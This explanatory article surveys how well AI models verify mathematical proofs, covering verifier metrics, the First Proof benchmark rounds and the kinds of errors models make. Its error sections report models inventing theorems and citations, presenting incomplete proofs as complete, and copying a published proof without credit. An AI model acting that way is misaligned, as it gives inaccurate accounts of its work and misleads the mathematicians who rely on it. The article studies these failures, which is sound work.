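# How reliably AI models check their own mathematical reasoning

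## What does it mean for a model to check its own mathematics?

In self-verification, an AI model judges solutions that it produced itself. In mathematics, the model receives a problem and its earlier solution and judges whether the solution is correct, sometimes naming the step where the argument fails. A model that judges solutions, whether its own or another model's, is called a verifier, and the model that wrote the solution is called the solver. Developers use verifiers to choose among several attempts at a problem and to reward good reasoning during training. Researchers test verifiers by comparing their verdicts with a known answer or with the judgement of expert mathematicians.

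AI systems now produce research mathematics in bulk. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of results from an unreleased model, each of which took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 722 papers on 372 open problems. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier research. Some 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a proof assistant (software that checks every logical step of a proof written in a formal language). Somebody has to read the prose to check the others. When Aaronson (2026) described the release a day later in *The Mathocalypse*, almost no human had understood any of the proofs. He quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who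 could not read the paper on a problem she had long worked on without AI help. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Anthropic's model Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Models now write proofs faster than people can read them, so it matters whether a model can tell a sound proof from a flawed one, including when the proof is its own.

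### How a reasoning model produces a solution

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and samples the next token, which means drawing it at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). If two tokens' scores differ by 1, the odds favor the higher-scoring token by about 2.7 to 1 at temperature 1 and about 7.4 to 1 at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the higher-scoring token is chosen over the other practically every time.

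Models sample their outputs, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, or accept a proof it rejected earlier. One attempt is therefore weak evidence of what a model can do. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a test of university-level proofs, averaged each model's scores over four responses sampled at temperature 1.0. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), which compared 37 models as solvers and verifiers, sampled at temperature 0.7.

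A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning at length, in what is called a chain of thought, before it answers. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* traces the idea to 2022, when researchers noticed that ordinary language models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems if the prompt included worked examples, or just an instruction to think step by step. From 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1, developers trained models to write a chain of thought without being prompted to.

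A chain of thought may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 experiment in which Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct chains of thought with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and performance on a formal reasoning task did not drop. Another 2025 study, of open models on benchmark mathematics questions, found that between 30% and 60% of the steps had minimal causal effect on the answer. Researchers on both sides of the argument accept that findings from smaller open models may not carry over to the newest commercial ones. Still, a line such as "let me check this" in a chain of thought is weak evidence that any effective check followed.

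Checking is a separate problem from solving partly because of how models are trained. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) recounts that much of the progress in open reasoning models came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the stored one, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, a solution that "cancels" the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 would earn the full reward despite the invalid step. The method doesn't work for a problem such as "prove that there are infinitely many primes", because the question already states the conclusion and leaves no final answer to compare.

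### Matching an answer, judging a proof, finding the fault

Studies of "verification" measure several different abilities, and their results are easy to confuse.

In final-answer checking, the verifier decides whether a number, a formula or a completed puzzle is right. The correct verdict is easy to establish. Lu and colleagues compared answers with the stored solution by exact match, and for puzzles with several valid solutions, such as Sudoku, they checked answers against the puzzle's rules.

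Proof checking means deciding whether a written argument establishes its conclusion. A program can't decide this by matching strings, so researchers pay mathematicians to label the proofs. Pandit and colleagues had experts grade 200 solutions, containing 1,860 steps, that three leading models wrote to recent olympiad-level problems. The work took more than 500 hours. A step fails if it contains a mistake, relies on an earlier mistake, or invokes a result without sufficient support, and one failed step fails the whole solution. Under these rules, Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but only 4 of its 72 solutions.

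Locating an error is harder still, because the verifier must say which step fails. Pandit and colleagues ask for the first faulty step. Kong and colleagues consider this insufficient, because the first error in a model's proof is often a slip in notation, while the error that invalidates the argument comes later. Their experts separate "fatal" errors, which invalidate the whole proof, from "recoverable" ones, which a small correction would fix. A proof with one harmless slip can therefore fail under the olympiad rules and pass under theirs, so scores from the two tests are not interchangeable. Kong and colleagues also grade each verdict twice, once on whether "valid" or "invalid" is correct and once on whether the stated reasons agree with the experts' analysis, since a verifier can reject a bad proof for an error that isn't there.

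### Checking while solving and checking afterwards

A reasoning model may test its work before giving an answer, for example by computing a value, writing "wait", trying a second method and changing course. Lu and colleagues call this spontaneous self-verification. They call it forced self-verification when someone gives the finished solution back to a model and asks it to judge it. To estimate how common the spontaneous kind is, they searched the solutions of 21 models for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong". The phrases appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. Counting phrases doesn't measure how many of these checks caught an error.

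For the forced check, Lu and colleagues gave the verifier the problem and the solver's answer, let it write a chain of thought, and required a final verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". Researchers can score these verdicts for accuracy, and most of the figures on self-verification come from experiments of this type. Checking while solving also affects the forced check. If a solver has already repaired every mistake it could detect, only those it could not detect remain, and the same model is less likely to catch them on a second look. Lu and colleagues hypothesize that this is why a forced check adds so little in the models that check themselves most while solving.

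In self-verification, a model makes the second pass over its own work, but another model or a person can also do it. In cross-family verification, the solver and verifier belong to different model families, as when a Qwen model judges a Llama model's work. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes a case where a person did the checking. In October 2025, Ernest Ryu, then a mathematician at UCLA, used ChatGPT on a problem in optimization theory that dated from 1983. The model kept producing incorrect proofs that contained useful fragments. Ryu, who said he "had to play the role of the verifier," found the errors, kept the sound parts and fed them back to the model. After about 12 hours of work over three days, he had a proof of a simplified version of the problem.

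### Is checking easier than solving?

Self-verification rests on the hope that a model that can't reliably solve a problem may still be able to recognise a correct solution. Sudoku is the usual example. Filling in a hard grid can take a long search, while checking a completed one takes 27 inspections, one for each row, column and box, plus a check that the given digits are unchanged. Wei calls this difference the asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, and considers it one of the most important ideas in AI because reinforcement learning can exploit it. Computer science has a related formal distinction between the class P, which contains problems whose solutions are easy to find, and the class NP, which contains problems whose solutions are easy to verify (Bonato, 2018). Most computer scientists believe that NP is the larger class.

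Work on reasoning models often applies to proofs the idea that checking a solution is easier than finding one. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) treats a solution as a path of deductions from premises to conclusion, in which the solver must find the whole path but the verifier only has to confirm that each step holds. This argument is persuasive when every step is written out. It is also persuasive when the verifier has help that a model checking its own answer to an open problem would lack. In the testing pipeline of *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), for example, the models that grade solutions have the reference answer, the official solution or both, which makes their job easier than the solver's.

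The asymmetry also varies with the subject. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers helped more on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than on questions of fact, where confirming an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Sometimes checking is harder than generating. It is easy to write a computer program that halts, but no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that research on self-improving models tends to assume that models verify better than they generate. It cites earlier work that found this assumption fragile when verifiers are imperfect, as well as cases in which models generated better than they verified.

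Prose proofs do not fit this picture well. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls the definition that David Hilbert gave about a century ago, in which a proof is a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones. A statement B follows if some statement A and the statement "A implies B" both appear before it. Checking such a proof may take a long time, but it is mechanical, like checking a Sudoku grid. Mathematicians hardly ever write proofs this way. They skip steps that they expect the reader to supply, cite theorems without going through the conditions, and write "similarly" for cases they leave out. To check a prose proof, a verifier has to prove the missing steps, which may be as hard as anything the author wrote down.

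Pandit and colleagues give two examples of faulty steps that human graders caught but an open model acting as verifier, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, accepted. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality for a single input and then claimed that it held in general. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 argued by cases and left a case out. The omitted case is the more instructive example because there is no false sentence to find, so the verifier has to work out which cases the argument needs.

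The same paper tests the assumption directly. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judge their own solutions step by step. For each problem, they compared the share of steps the model had got right as a solver with the share it labelled correctly as a verifier. The models scored higher as verifiers on all but a few problems, which Pandit and colleagues take as grounds for optimism. This is an easy test, though, because a verifier that labelled every step "correct" would agree with the experts on exactly the steps that were correct, and so match the solver's score without finding a single error. Claude Sonnet 4 came close to this, labelling the great majority of steps "correct" whichever model had written them.

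### Measuring a verifier

A useful verifier needs both a high true positive rate (TPR), the share of valid solutions it accepts, and a high true negative rate (TNR), the share of flawed solutions it rejects. Some papers instead report the false positive rate, which is 1 − TNR. Raising the TPR often lowers the TNR. In the extreme case, a verifier that accepts everything has a TPR of 100% and a TNR of zero. A milder form of this, a high TPR with a low TNR, is called over-acceptance.

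Pandit and colleagues combine the two rates in two ways:

- Balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2, the ordinary mean.
- Balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR), the harmonic mean, which stays low if either rate is low.

A verifier that accepts everything has a balanced accuracy of 50%, no better than tossing a coin, and a balanced F1 of zero. In practice the two can lie almost as far apart. When Llama-3.3-70B had to name the first faulty step in the *Hard2Verify* solutions, its balanced accuracy was 49.4% and its balanced F1 was 2.5%. (The F1 score common elsewhere in machine learning combines TPR with precision, and its values are not comparable with these.)

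A user of the verifier wants to know how far to trust a solution it has accepted, which neither combination measures. Precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct, does measure this, and it depends on how many of the solutions were correct to begin with. Suppose a model writes 100 proofs, of which 20 are valid, and a verifier with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 60% judges them all.

| | Valid proofs (20) | Flawed proofs (80) | Total |
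|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| Rejected | 2 | 48 | 50 |

The verifier accepts 50 proofs, of which 18 are valid, so its precision is only 36%, although its balanced accuracy is 75% and its balanced F1 is 72%. Plain accuracy is also misleading, because the verifier gives the right verdict on 66 of the 100 proofs, while a useless one that rejected every proof would be right on 80.

If 80 of the 100 proofs had been valid, the same verifier would have accepted 72 valid proofs and 8 flawed ones, for a precision of 90%. To reach 90% on the original set without rejecting any more valid proofs, it would have to reject 78 of the 80 flawed ones, a TNR of 97.5%. On hard problems, where most attempts fail, a verifier must therefore reject a much larger share of flawed proofs to reach the same precision as on easy ones.

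Lu and colleagues measure what a verifier contributes by its "verifier gain", which is the verifier's precision minus the solver's unaided accuracy. In the example, the solver is right 20% of the time and accepted proofs are right 36% of the time, so the gain is 16 percentage points. The measure is based on rejection sampling, in which the solver keeps producing new solutions until the verifier accepts one. If attempts are unlimited and the solver has some chance of success, the accuracy of the accepted solution approaches the verifier's precision. Lu and colleagues tested 144 pairings of solver and verifier, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. Verifier gain predicted the improvement they observed, and the prediction was better with ten attempts than with three.

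## What mistakes do reasoning models make, and how do they differ from human mistakes?

When a reasoning model fails at research mathematics, it usually still produces something that looks like a finished proof, and the error is often in the step the argument depends on. The model may cite a theorem too weak for the argument, rely on a false lemma (an intermediate result), or call the hard part "standard" without proving it. Most of the detailed evidence comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians give AI systems problems they have solved but not yet published.

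### The First Proof tests

An 11-person team ran the first round in February 2026 as an informal experiment, giving anyone a week to prove ten lemmas from the team's own unreleased papers. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026), and five of its proofs appeared to be correct (Howlett, *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, 2026). Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia seemed to prove six, though experts disagreed about one of them. The best public models had proved only two in the team's own trials, and outsiders who linked several models to find one another's mistakes added one more. Nobody graded the entries formally, and the organizers found some nearly impossible to vet (Harvard Mathematics Department, *first proofs second batch of math problems test ai*).

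*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, which was a proper benchmark. Mathematicians contributed ten problems, each with an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages. The organizers ran every system themselves, allowed 24 hours and gave no help. About 30 specialists then refereed the anonymized solutions as they would for a journal, with at least two reports on each. A solution passed if the editors judged it "essentially flawless" or in need of only minor revisions. Referees considered a revision minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to make it without checking the result. Kong and colleagues use a similar test to separate recoverable from fatal errors. Poor writing or citation could not lower a correct proof's rating below "minor revisions".

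Three of the four systems were harnesses, meaning software that calls one or more models many times and has them check and revise the work. The fourth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, received a single prompt per problem.

| System, second round | Models used | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich, Aarhus) | Mainly GPT-5.5 Pro, with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
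| UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | – | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Princeton Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil has only nine verdicts because errors in OpenAI's service stopped it from answering one problem. The organizers thought it would plausibly have passed that one too, which explains the "six or seven" in Howlett's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026). The Princeton team reported that timeouts had corrupted parts of its run, so its score may understate what the system can do. The UCLA harness cost about 40 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and passed the same five problems. ProofCouncil, which could consult models from other companies, passed two problems that neither of those systems did.

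*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a later system, Ansatz, passed all ten of these problems. A model judged nine of those passes, and the tenth was a partial result, so the score isn't comparable with scores given by a panel of referees.

The third round, in October 2026, used ten new problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. Referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. An incorrect solution could now lose points, while a blank or openly partial one scored zero for correctness. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI work in formal mathematics, notes that this scoring takes into account the burden of reading a wrong proof. It also warns against combining the two rounds into a single success rate, because the problems and the scoring changed. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark*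 (2026) is the source for which models each system used, and *Continual Graph Memory* is the source for MerLean's and Siege's scores.

| System, third round | Models used | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and GPT-6 Astra, with two Claude models and a Gemini model | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 (declined five) |
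| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

Each problem was solved by at least one system. First Proof (2026) reports costs of $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone. MerLean, which used GPT-6 Astra, got three fewer problems right than the model did alone, so building a larger system around a model did not always help. Every submission from Humanize contained major errors, and reviewers found the system generally less capable than the leading model of December 2025.

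### Theorems that are weaker than the model needs, or don't exist

The second-round reports are more useful for studying errors because the editors published a reasoned verdict on each of the 39 submissions. One of the clearest cases comes from a problem about whether a randomly driven heat equation can have more than one invariant measure, a probability distribution that stays the same as the system evolves. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro correctly found one such measure and then had to show that there was no other. To do this, it cited a known result as holding for every starting point, but the result holds only for *almost* every starting point.

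That "almost" allows exceptions with probability zero under the measure already found. But a second invariant measure could be concentrated entirely on those exceptions, so the cited result does not establish what the model had to prove. The submission described this as the "key point" of the argument. The editors thought a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error. ProofCouncil, which mainly used the same base model, solved the problem by a different route from the human proof, and all three referees called its solution essentially flawless.

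Models sometimes cite theorems that do not exist. Larry Guth of MIT set a problem in metric geometry, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered it with a "Quoted Theorem" that it attributed to Proposition 9.1 of one of Guth's papers. The paper contains no such statement. The invented theorem was essentially equivalent to the problem, so the rest of the proof was trivial. On an algebra problem, Princeton's Momus invented a definition and supported it by citing a paper written before the concept existed in the generality the problem required.

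In a third case, the same fault occurred even when the model ran inside a harness. The problem concerned weighted sums of random variables. Both ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA system, which runs on the same model, based their proofs on two lemmas that they credited to the literature, but the cited sources do not appear to contain either one. Referees constructed a counterexample to UCLA's first lemma. They also noted that a slightly weaker form of ChatGPT's first lemma would imply a version of Csóka's conjecture, which is still open, so the model had in effect cited an unsolved problem as a known result.

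Models also fail to credit their sources, even when the mathematics is correct. Three systems solved a problem by Richard Schwartz about Möbius bands by adapting the proof in his recent paper on a related question. They followed it line by line in places and even kept the labels B, T, D and H. Two of them never cited the paper, and the third cited it only as background for a different part of the argument. The editors said that a journal would have flagged such a submission from a human for plagiarism. By the third round, First Proof found citation much better but still judged it adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

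### Careful detail everywhere except the hard step

The referees repeatedly saw solutions that worked through routine material meticulously and rushed the difficult part. A problem about matroids, combinatorial structures that generalize linear independence, is a good example because its authors had predicted where an AI would have trouble. Before the test, they divided the proof into three steps: recognizing that the answer is yes, constructing a certain map, and verifying that the map sends objects where it should. They gave a sufficiently advanced AI a 60–70% chance on the first two steps and 40–50% on the verification.

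None of the four systems passed. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote a clear solution that covered easy material at length but gave only one vague paragraph at the crucial point, appealing to standard arguments and citing important but irrelevant works. ProofCouncil presented the unproved claim as a fact from the literature, citing one source that covers only a special case and another that is unrelated. The referees believed the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof. Assessing a one-sentence gap like this can take an expert days.

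Long calculations can hide a gap just as well. After the first round, Howlett described models making a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious computation, where a reader can easily miss it. Mathematicians are used to skimming such passages because competent authors seldom make mistakes there that matter.

Other errors are much easier to find. Momus stated two false inequalities on the first page of its answer to Guth's problem. One referee refuted them by rescaling. If every length in the problem grows by a factor of c, the left sides grow by c⁴ and the right sides by c⁵, so making the figure large enough or small enough will break each inequality, whichever way the sign points. The check takes a minute and needs no knowledge of the proof. Later parts of the text suggest that the model had noticed something was wrong, but it didn't correct the inequalities.

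### Solving a different problem

A model can also prove a true statement other than the one it was asked to prove. UCLA's answer to Guth's problem proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. Momus tried to prove that the answer to a yes-or-no question in computability theory is no, when it is yes. It also added an unnecessary hypothesis and spent most of the solution verifying it.

Google DeepMind found this kind of substitution on a larger scale when it tried its agent Aletheia on 700 open problems (The Decoder, *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*). The company's paper, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), reports that of the 200 candidate solutions experts could grade, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question the problem's author had meant. The other 50 relied on loose wording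 or a trivial reading of the problem, so a verifier that looked only for invalid steps would have accepted them too.

A year earlier, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) had studied a simpler version of this failure in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. They changed a few words in well-known puzzles to make them trivial, and called the results "unpuzzles". In the classic river-crossing puzzle, for instance, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage in a boat that holds only one of them. If the boat has room for all three, the farmer can cross once. The models of the time did well on the original puzzles but often failed the trivial ones, typically by reproducing parts of the famous solution. They did better when Malek and colleagues kept the easy logic but replaced the familiar setting. This showed that the models could do the reasoning, but the familiar wording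 led them to recall a stored answer.

The study's scores are outdated because the models it tested are several generations old, but the mechanism may still matter for research problems. Schwartz's Möbius problem resembled a published theorem closely enough that three systems could adapt the theorem's proof. Momus instead applied the theorem directly to the problem, even though the theorem's assumptions do not hold there.

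### Losing track in long puzzles

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. Adding disks doesn't make the next move harder to choose, but the solver has to keep track of every disk's position for longer, and one error in that record can make the later moves wrong.

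In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used this puzzle and three others to compare reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. On the smallest puzzles the ordinary models did as well or better, and on medium ones the reasoning models did better. On the largest, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a 31-move Hanoi puzzle almost every time but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves, so size alone didn't explain the failures. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the model had seen few river-crossing puzzles in training.

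Critics replied that the experiment tested whether models could write out long lists of moves more than whether they could reason. The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Alex Lawsen, who listed Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen later described the paper as a joke that had gone viral, but it made two serious points. First, some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat for three cannot get six or more pairs of passengers across under the rules. The Apple team had counted the models' failures on these puzzles as errors. Second, when Lawsen asked models for a short program that prints the moves for the fifteen-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of the moves themselves, they wrote it correctly. This shows that the models knew the algorithm, though they could have memorized it, since it appears in many textbooks.

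Lawsen's third objection, that a full list of moves would not fit in the permitted output, holds only for the largest puzzles. At five tokens a move, a Tower of Hanoi solution with fifteen disks would take over 160,000 tokens, beyond the models' limit of about 64,000, but one with ten disks would take only about 5,000. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues settled much of the dispute by rerunning both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When given only solvable river crossings, the models handled cases with more than 100 pairs of passengers, but they still began to fail at the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, or 255 moves, even when they could work in stages.

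Compounding errors account for much of this. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete all 1,023 moves correctly in about 36% of attempts (0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36). At 99% per move, it will succeed about once in 29,000 attempts. A small, steady error rate can therefore make the score collapse without a sudden loss of ability, although this doesn't explain why the chains of thought got shorter. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used separate model calls for each move of a 20-disk puzzle, put the answers to a vote, and completed more than a million moves without a mistake. Models of that period could thus reason through each step but could not reliably carry out a long procedure in one pass.

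People working by hand also lose count in a thousand-move puzzle, but they usually know this is likely and write a program or check the position as they go. A long research proof is hard for a model in a similar way, because the model has to keep its definitions and assumptions fixed over many pages. In some long chains of thought, the model stops making progress and repeats itself.

### Errors in published human mathematics

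Human mathematicians publish errors too, and until recently nobody could look for them in bulk. In December 2026, Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* project released a large collection of research papers. The company's model Gemini 4 had translated their definitions, theorems and proofs into Lean. When the model can't prove a result as the paper states it, it may find a counterexample, in which case the project records the result as refuted.

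According to miho's report on the Czech site Root.cz, *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, the collection contains 25,031 papers, 90% of them from 2021 to 2026. The AI flags main results as refuted in about 4% of the papers and notes smaller reservations or differences in wording in 75%. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), in *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史*, counted 1,109 papers with refuted results.

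These are not confirmed errors. The AI may have mistranslated the paper, missed a condition or worked from an outdated version, and the collection includes preprints that no referee has seen. 新智元 notes that the records are labelled "agent-reviewed" and "not-contacted", the second meaning that nobody had yet asked the authors. Google DeepMind warns that humans still need to verify whether the formal statements match the originals. The 4% could also understate human error, because a flawed proof of a true theorem does not lead to a refutation.

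Two of the flagged papers had passed peer review. One, published in the *Journal of Modern Dynamics* in 2025, claims that certain averages approach 1. The AI produced a case in which their real part stays at one half. It proposed a repair for that claim but raised other objections that it could not resolve. The other paper, from the proceedings of a 2026 computer science conference, adds a rule to a proof system and claims that the larger system is more powerful. The AI objected that the new rule already follows from the old ones. If so, the rule adds no power, and three of the paper's claims are in doubt. miho treats both papers as disputed and does not report a reply from their authors.

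At least one author has confirmed a fault found in his work. Zeilberger (2026) wrote that the project had found a faulty step in the proof of a lemma in a 2018 paper of his, along with an easy fix, though the lemma was true. He called the mistake obvious in hindsight, "the kind of embarrassing bug that my lazy brain is sometimes liable to produce". He suspects the referees missed it because they believed the lemma and read the passage a little too quickly.

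Other AI systems have found human errors in much the same way. According to Scientific American, software from the company Math, Inc. can detect and correct minor errors while it formalizes papers. The Decoder reports that Aletheia caught an error that cryptography experts had missed.

### Would an informed human make these mistakes?

Mathematicians who have read many AI proofs tend to say that the errors feel unlike human ones. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, one of First Proof's organizers, told Howlett that a reader is tempted to conclude that "no human who would know what all these words mean" could have made such a mistake. People who use difficult technical vocabulary correctly usually understand the subject, so readers take correct usage as a sign of understanding. A model can use the vocabulary correctly without understanding the subject, which misleads them. Daniel Litt of the University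 of Toronto attributed the difference to honesty: "Students make errors, but they're definitely not trying to make errors."

These are impressions from experienced readers, and no experiment has tested them. First Proof did not give referees a mix of human and AI solutions and ask them to tell the two apart by their errors. Its human solutions went to a single referee beforehand, and their authors revised some of them in response, but Abouzaid and colleagues do not compare the faults in those drafts with those in the AI submissions. Comparing AI submissions with published papers is unfair to the models in one respect, because a model had at most 24 hours and no referee, while an author may have spent months revising a paper and then revised it again after journal review.

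The available error rates don't settle the matter either. OpenAI withdrew or repaired 17 proofs in October, or 4.6% of that month's results, which is close to the 4% of human papers that *Formal Papers* flags. But the 4.6% includes only errors that readers happened to find in four days, and the 4% is based on possible errors that a model reported in papers whose authors have not replied. By contrast, 22 of 39 submissions failed on the second-round First Proof problems, which the organizers had chosen to be hard for AI.

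The second-round verdicts allow a partial check of Litt's point about honesty. Of the 22 submissions that failed, the editors describe only four as openly admitting that the proof was incomplete. A fifth was labeled a partial solution at the start but then continued as though it were complete. In most cases, the tone of the text gave no warning of the failure. The instructions were partly responsible, since OpenAI's prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro included an order not to return "until a complete proof is achieved", which might lead a student to bluff too.

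The third round introduced a penalty for wrong answers, and Anthropic's Siege declined five of the ten problems. Three of the five solutions it submitted were correct, a precision of 60%, while GPT-6 Astra answered every problem and achieved 70%. Siege's caution would count as self-knowledge if it would have failed the problems it declined, but we can't tell that from the scores.

Mathematicians are hardly better at signalling doubt in their published papers. Zeilberger's lemma carried no warning, and presumably most of the results that *Formal Papers* disputes didn't either. Journals expect authors to assert what they believe they have proved. Readers of human work can get some information from the author's record, colleagues' interest in the result, or a conversation in which the author hesitates over a step, but they have none of this for a proof that a model has just written.

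The location of the errors may differ more. In First Proof, the typical fatal error was at the hardest step, where the model often gave a citation or the word "standard" in place of a proof. Zeilberger's error was a slip in an argument he could easily have written correctly. One confirmed case proves little about human mathematicians in general, and if the objection to the disputed ergodic theorem holds, that would be a human error at the center of a paper. Still, an expert usually knows which step is hardest and spends the most time on it. The models often identified the hardest step too, as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did when it labelled its "key point", but then supported it with a source that wasn't strong enough.

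### Does difficulty predict the errors?

People are more likely to make mistakes on a problem that takes months than on one that takes an afternoon. The second round of First Proof allows a rough test of whether models are too, because before any system was given the problems, the contributors recorded how long the work had taken or would take. Six of them gave a usable figure.

| Problem | Human effort | AI submissions that passed |
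|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| Computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| Metric geometry | About two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| Von Neumann algebras | Two to three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| Stochastic heat equation | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| Lattice theory | Four to five months for two people | 2 of 3 |

The AI systems did best on the two problems that people had solved fastest. The other problems don't follow this pattern, since the one that took people longest received two flawless AI proofs, and no system solved one that had taken a fortnight of part-time work. Six problems are too few for a firm conclusion, and the selection also skews the results. The organizers had tested candidate problems on several public models beforehand, and none of those models had solved any of the ten that remained,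 so the set lacks problems that are easy for both people and models.

Abouzaid and colleagues suggest that how closely a problem resembles results already in the literature matters more. The Möbius problem supports this view. Schwartz thought that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve it fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. All three systems that passed followed that proof. The problem on von Neumann algebras is evidence against the view. Its human solution also adapts a published argument, from groups to operator algebras, but the adaptation involves subtleties that were absent from the original. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and ProofCouncil both found a workable strategy but failed to prove the technical results it needed. One referee estimated that an expert would take between two days and a week to repair ProofCouncil's attempt.

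## Why do models get stuck in loops, or keep denying a true statement?

Some chains of thought never reach an answer, because the model goes over the same ground until it runs out of tokens. Others arrive at the right result and then contradict it. The documented cases fall into four patterns:

- Verbatim repetition: the model writes the same sentence or string of digits again and again.
- Restatement: the model expresses one idea in new words each time without adding to it.
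- Restarting: the model runs into a contradiction, begins again and makes the same mistake.
- Looping denial: the model repeatedly rejects a true statement, often one it has just derived.

### Repeating, restating and restarting

A model can go from restating a point to repeating it word for word within a single chain of thought. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small open reasoning model, a problem from the 2025 AIME, an American school competition. The letters A to L are randomly split into six pairs, and each pair is written in alphabetical order as a two-letter word. The task is to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. The model correctly counted the possible pairings, then explained several times, in different words, that each word consists of its two letters in alphabetical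 order. It then restated the question a few times and finally repeated that the word is "the pair sorted" until it ran out of tokens.

The same model got stuck in another way on a problem about eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It correctly worked out that the four digits in odd positions must sum to 18, as must the four in even positions. It then set aside the last digit, which is in an even position, but still required the other three even-position digits to sum to 18. Since all eight digits sum to 36, the last digit would have to be 0, which is not one of the allowed digits. The model wrote that this was a contradiction, went back to the divisibility rule, derived 18 again and made the same mistake. It repeated these steps about five more times before making a different mistake.

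Restarts of this kind are common when small models fail. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) counted how many failed attempts at the 2025 AIME resumed from a partial solution the model had already rejected. Under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable token, 83% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's failed attempts did this, as did 52% of a 7-billion-parameter model's. Random sampling lowered the figures to 48% and 38%.

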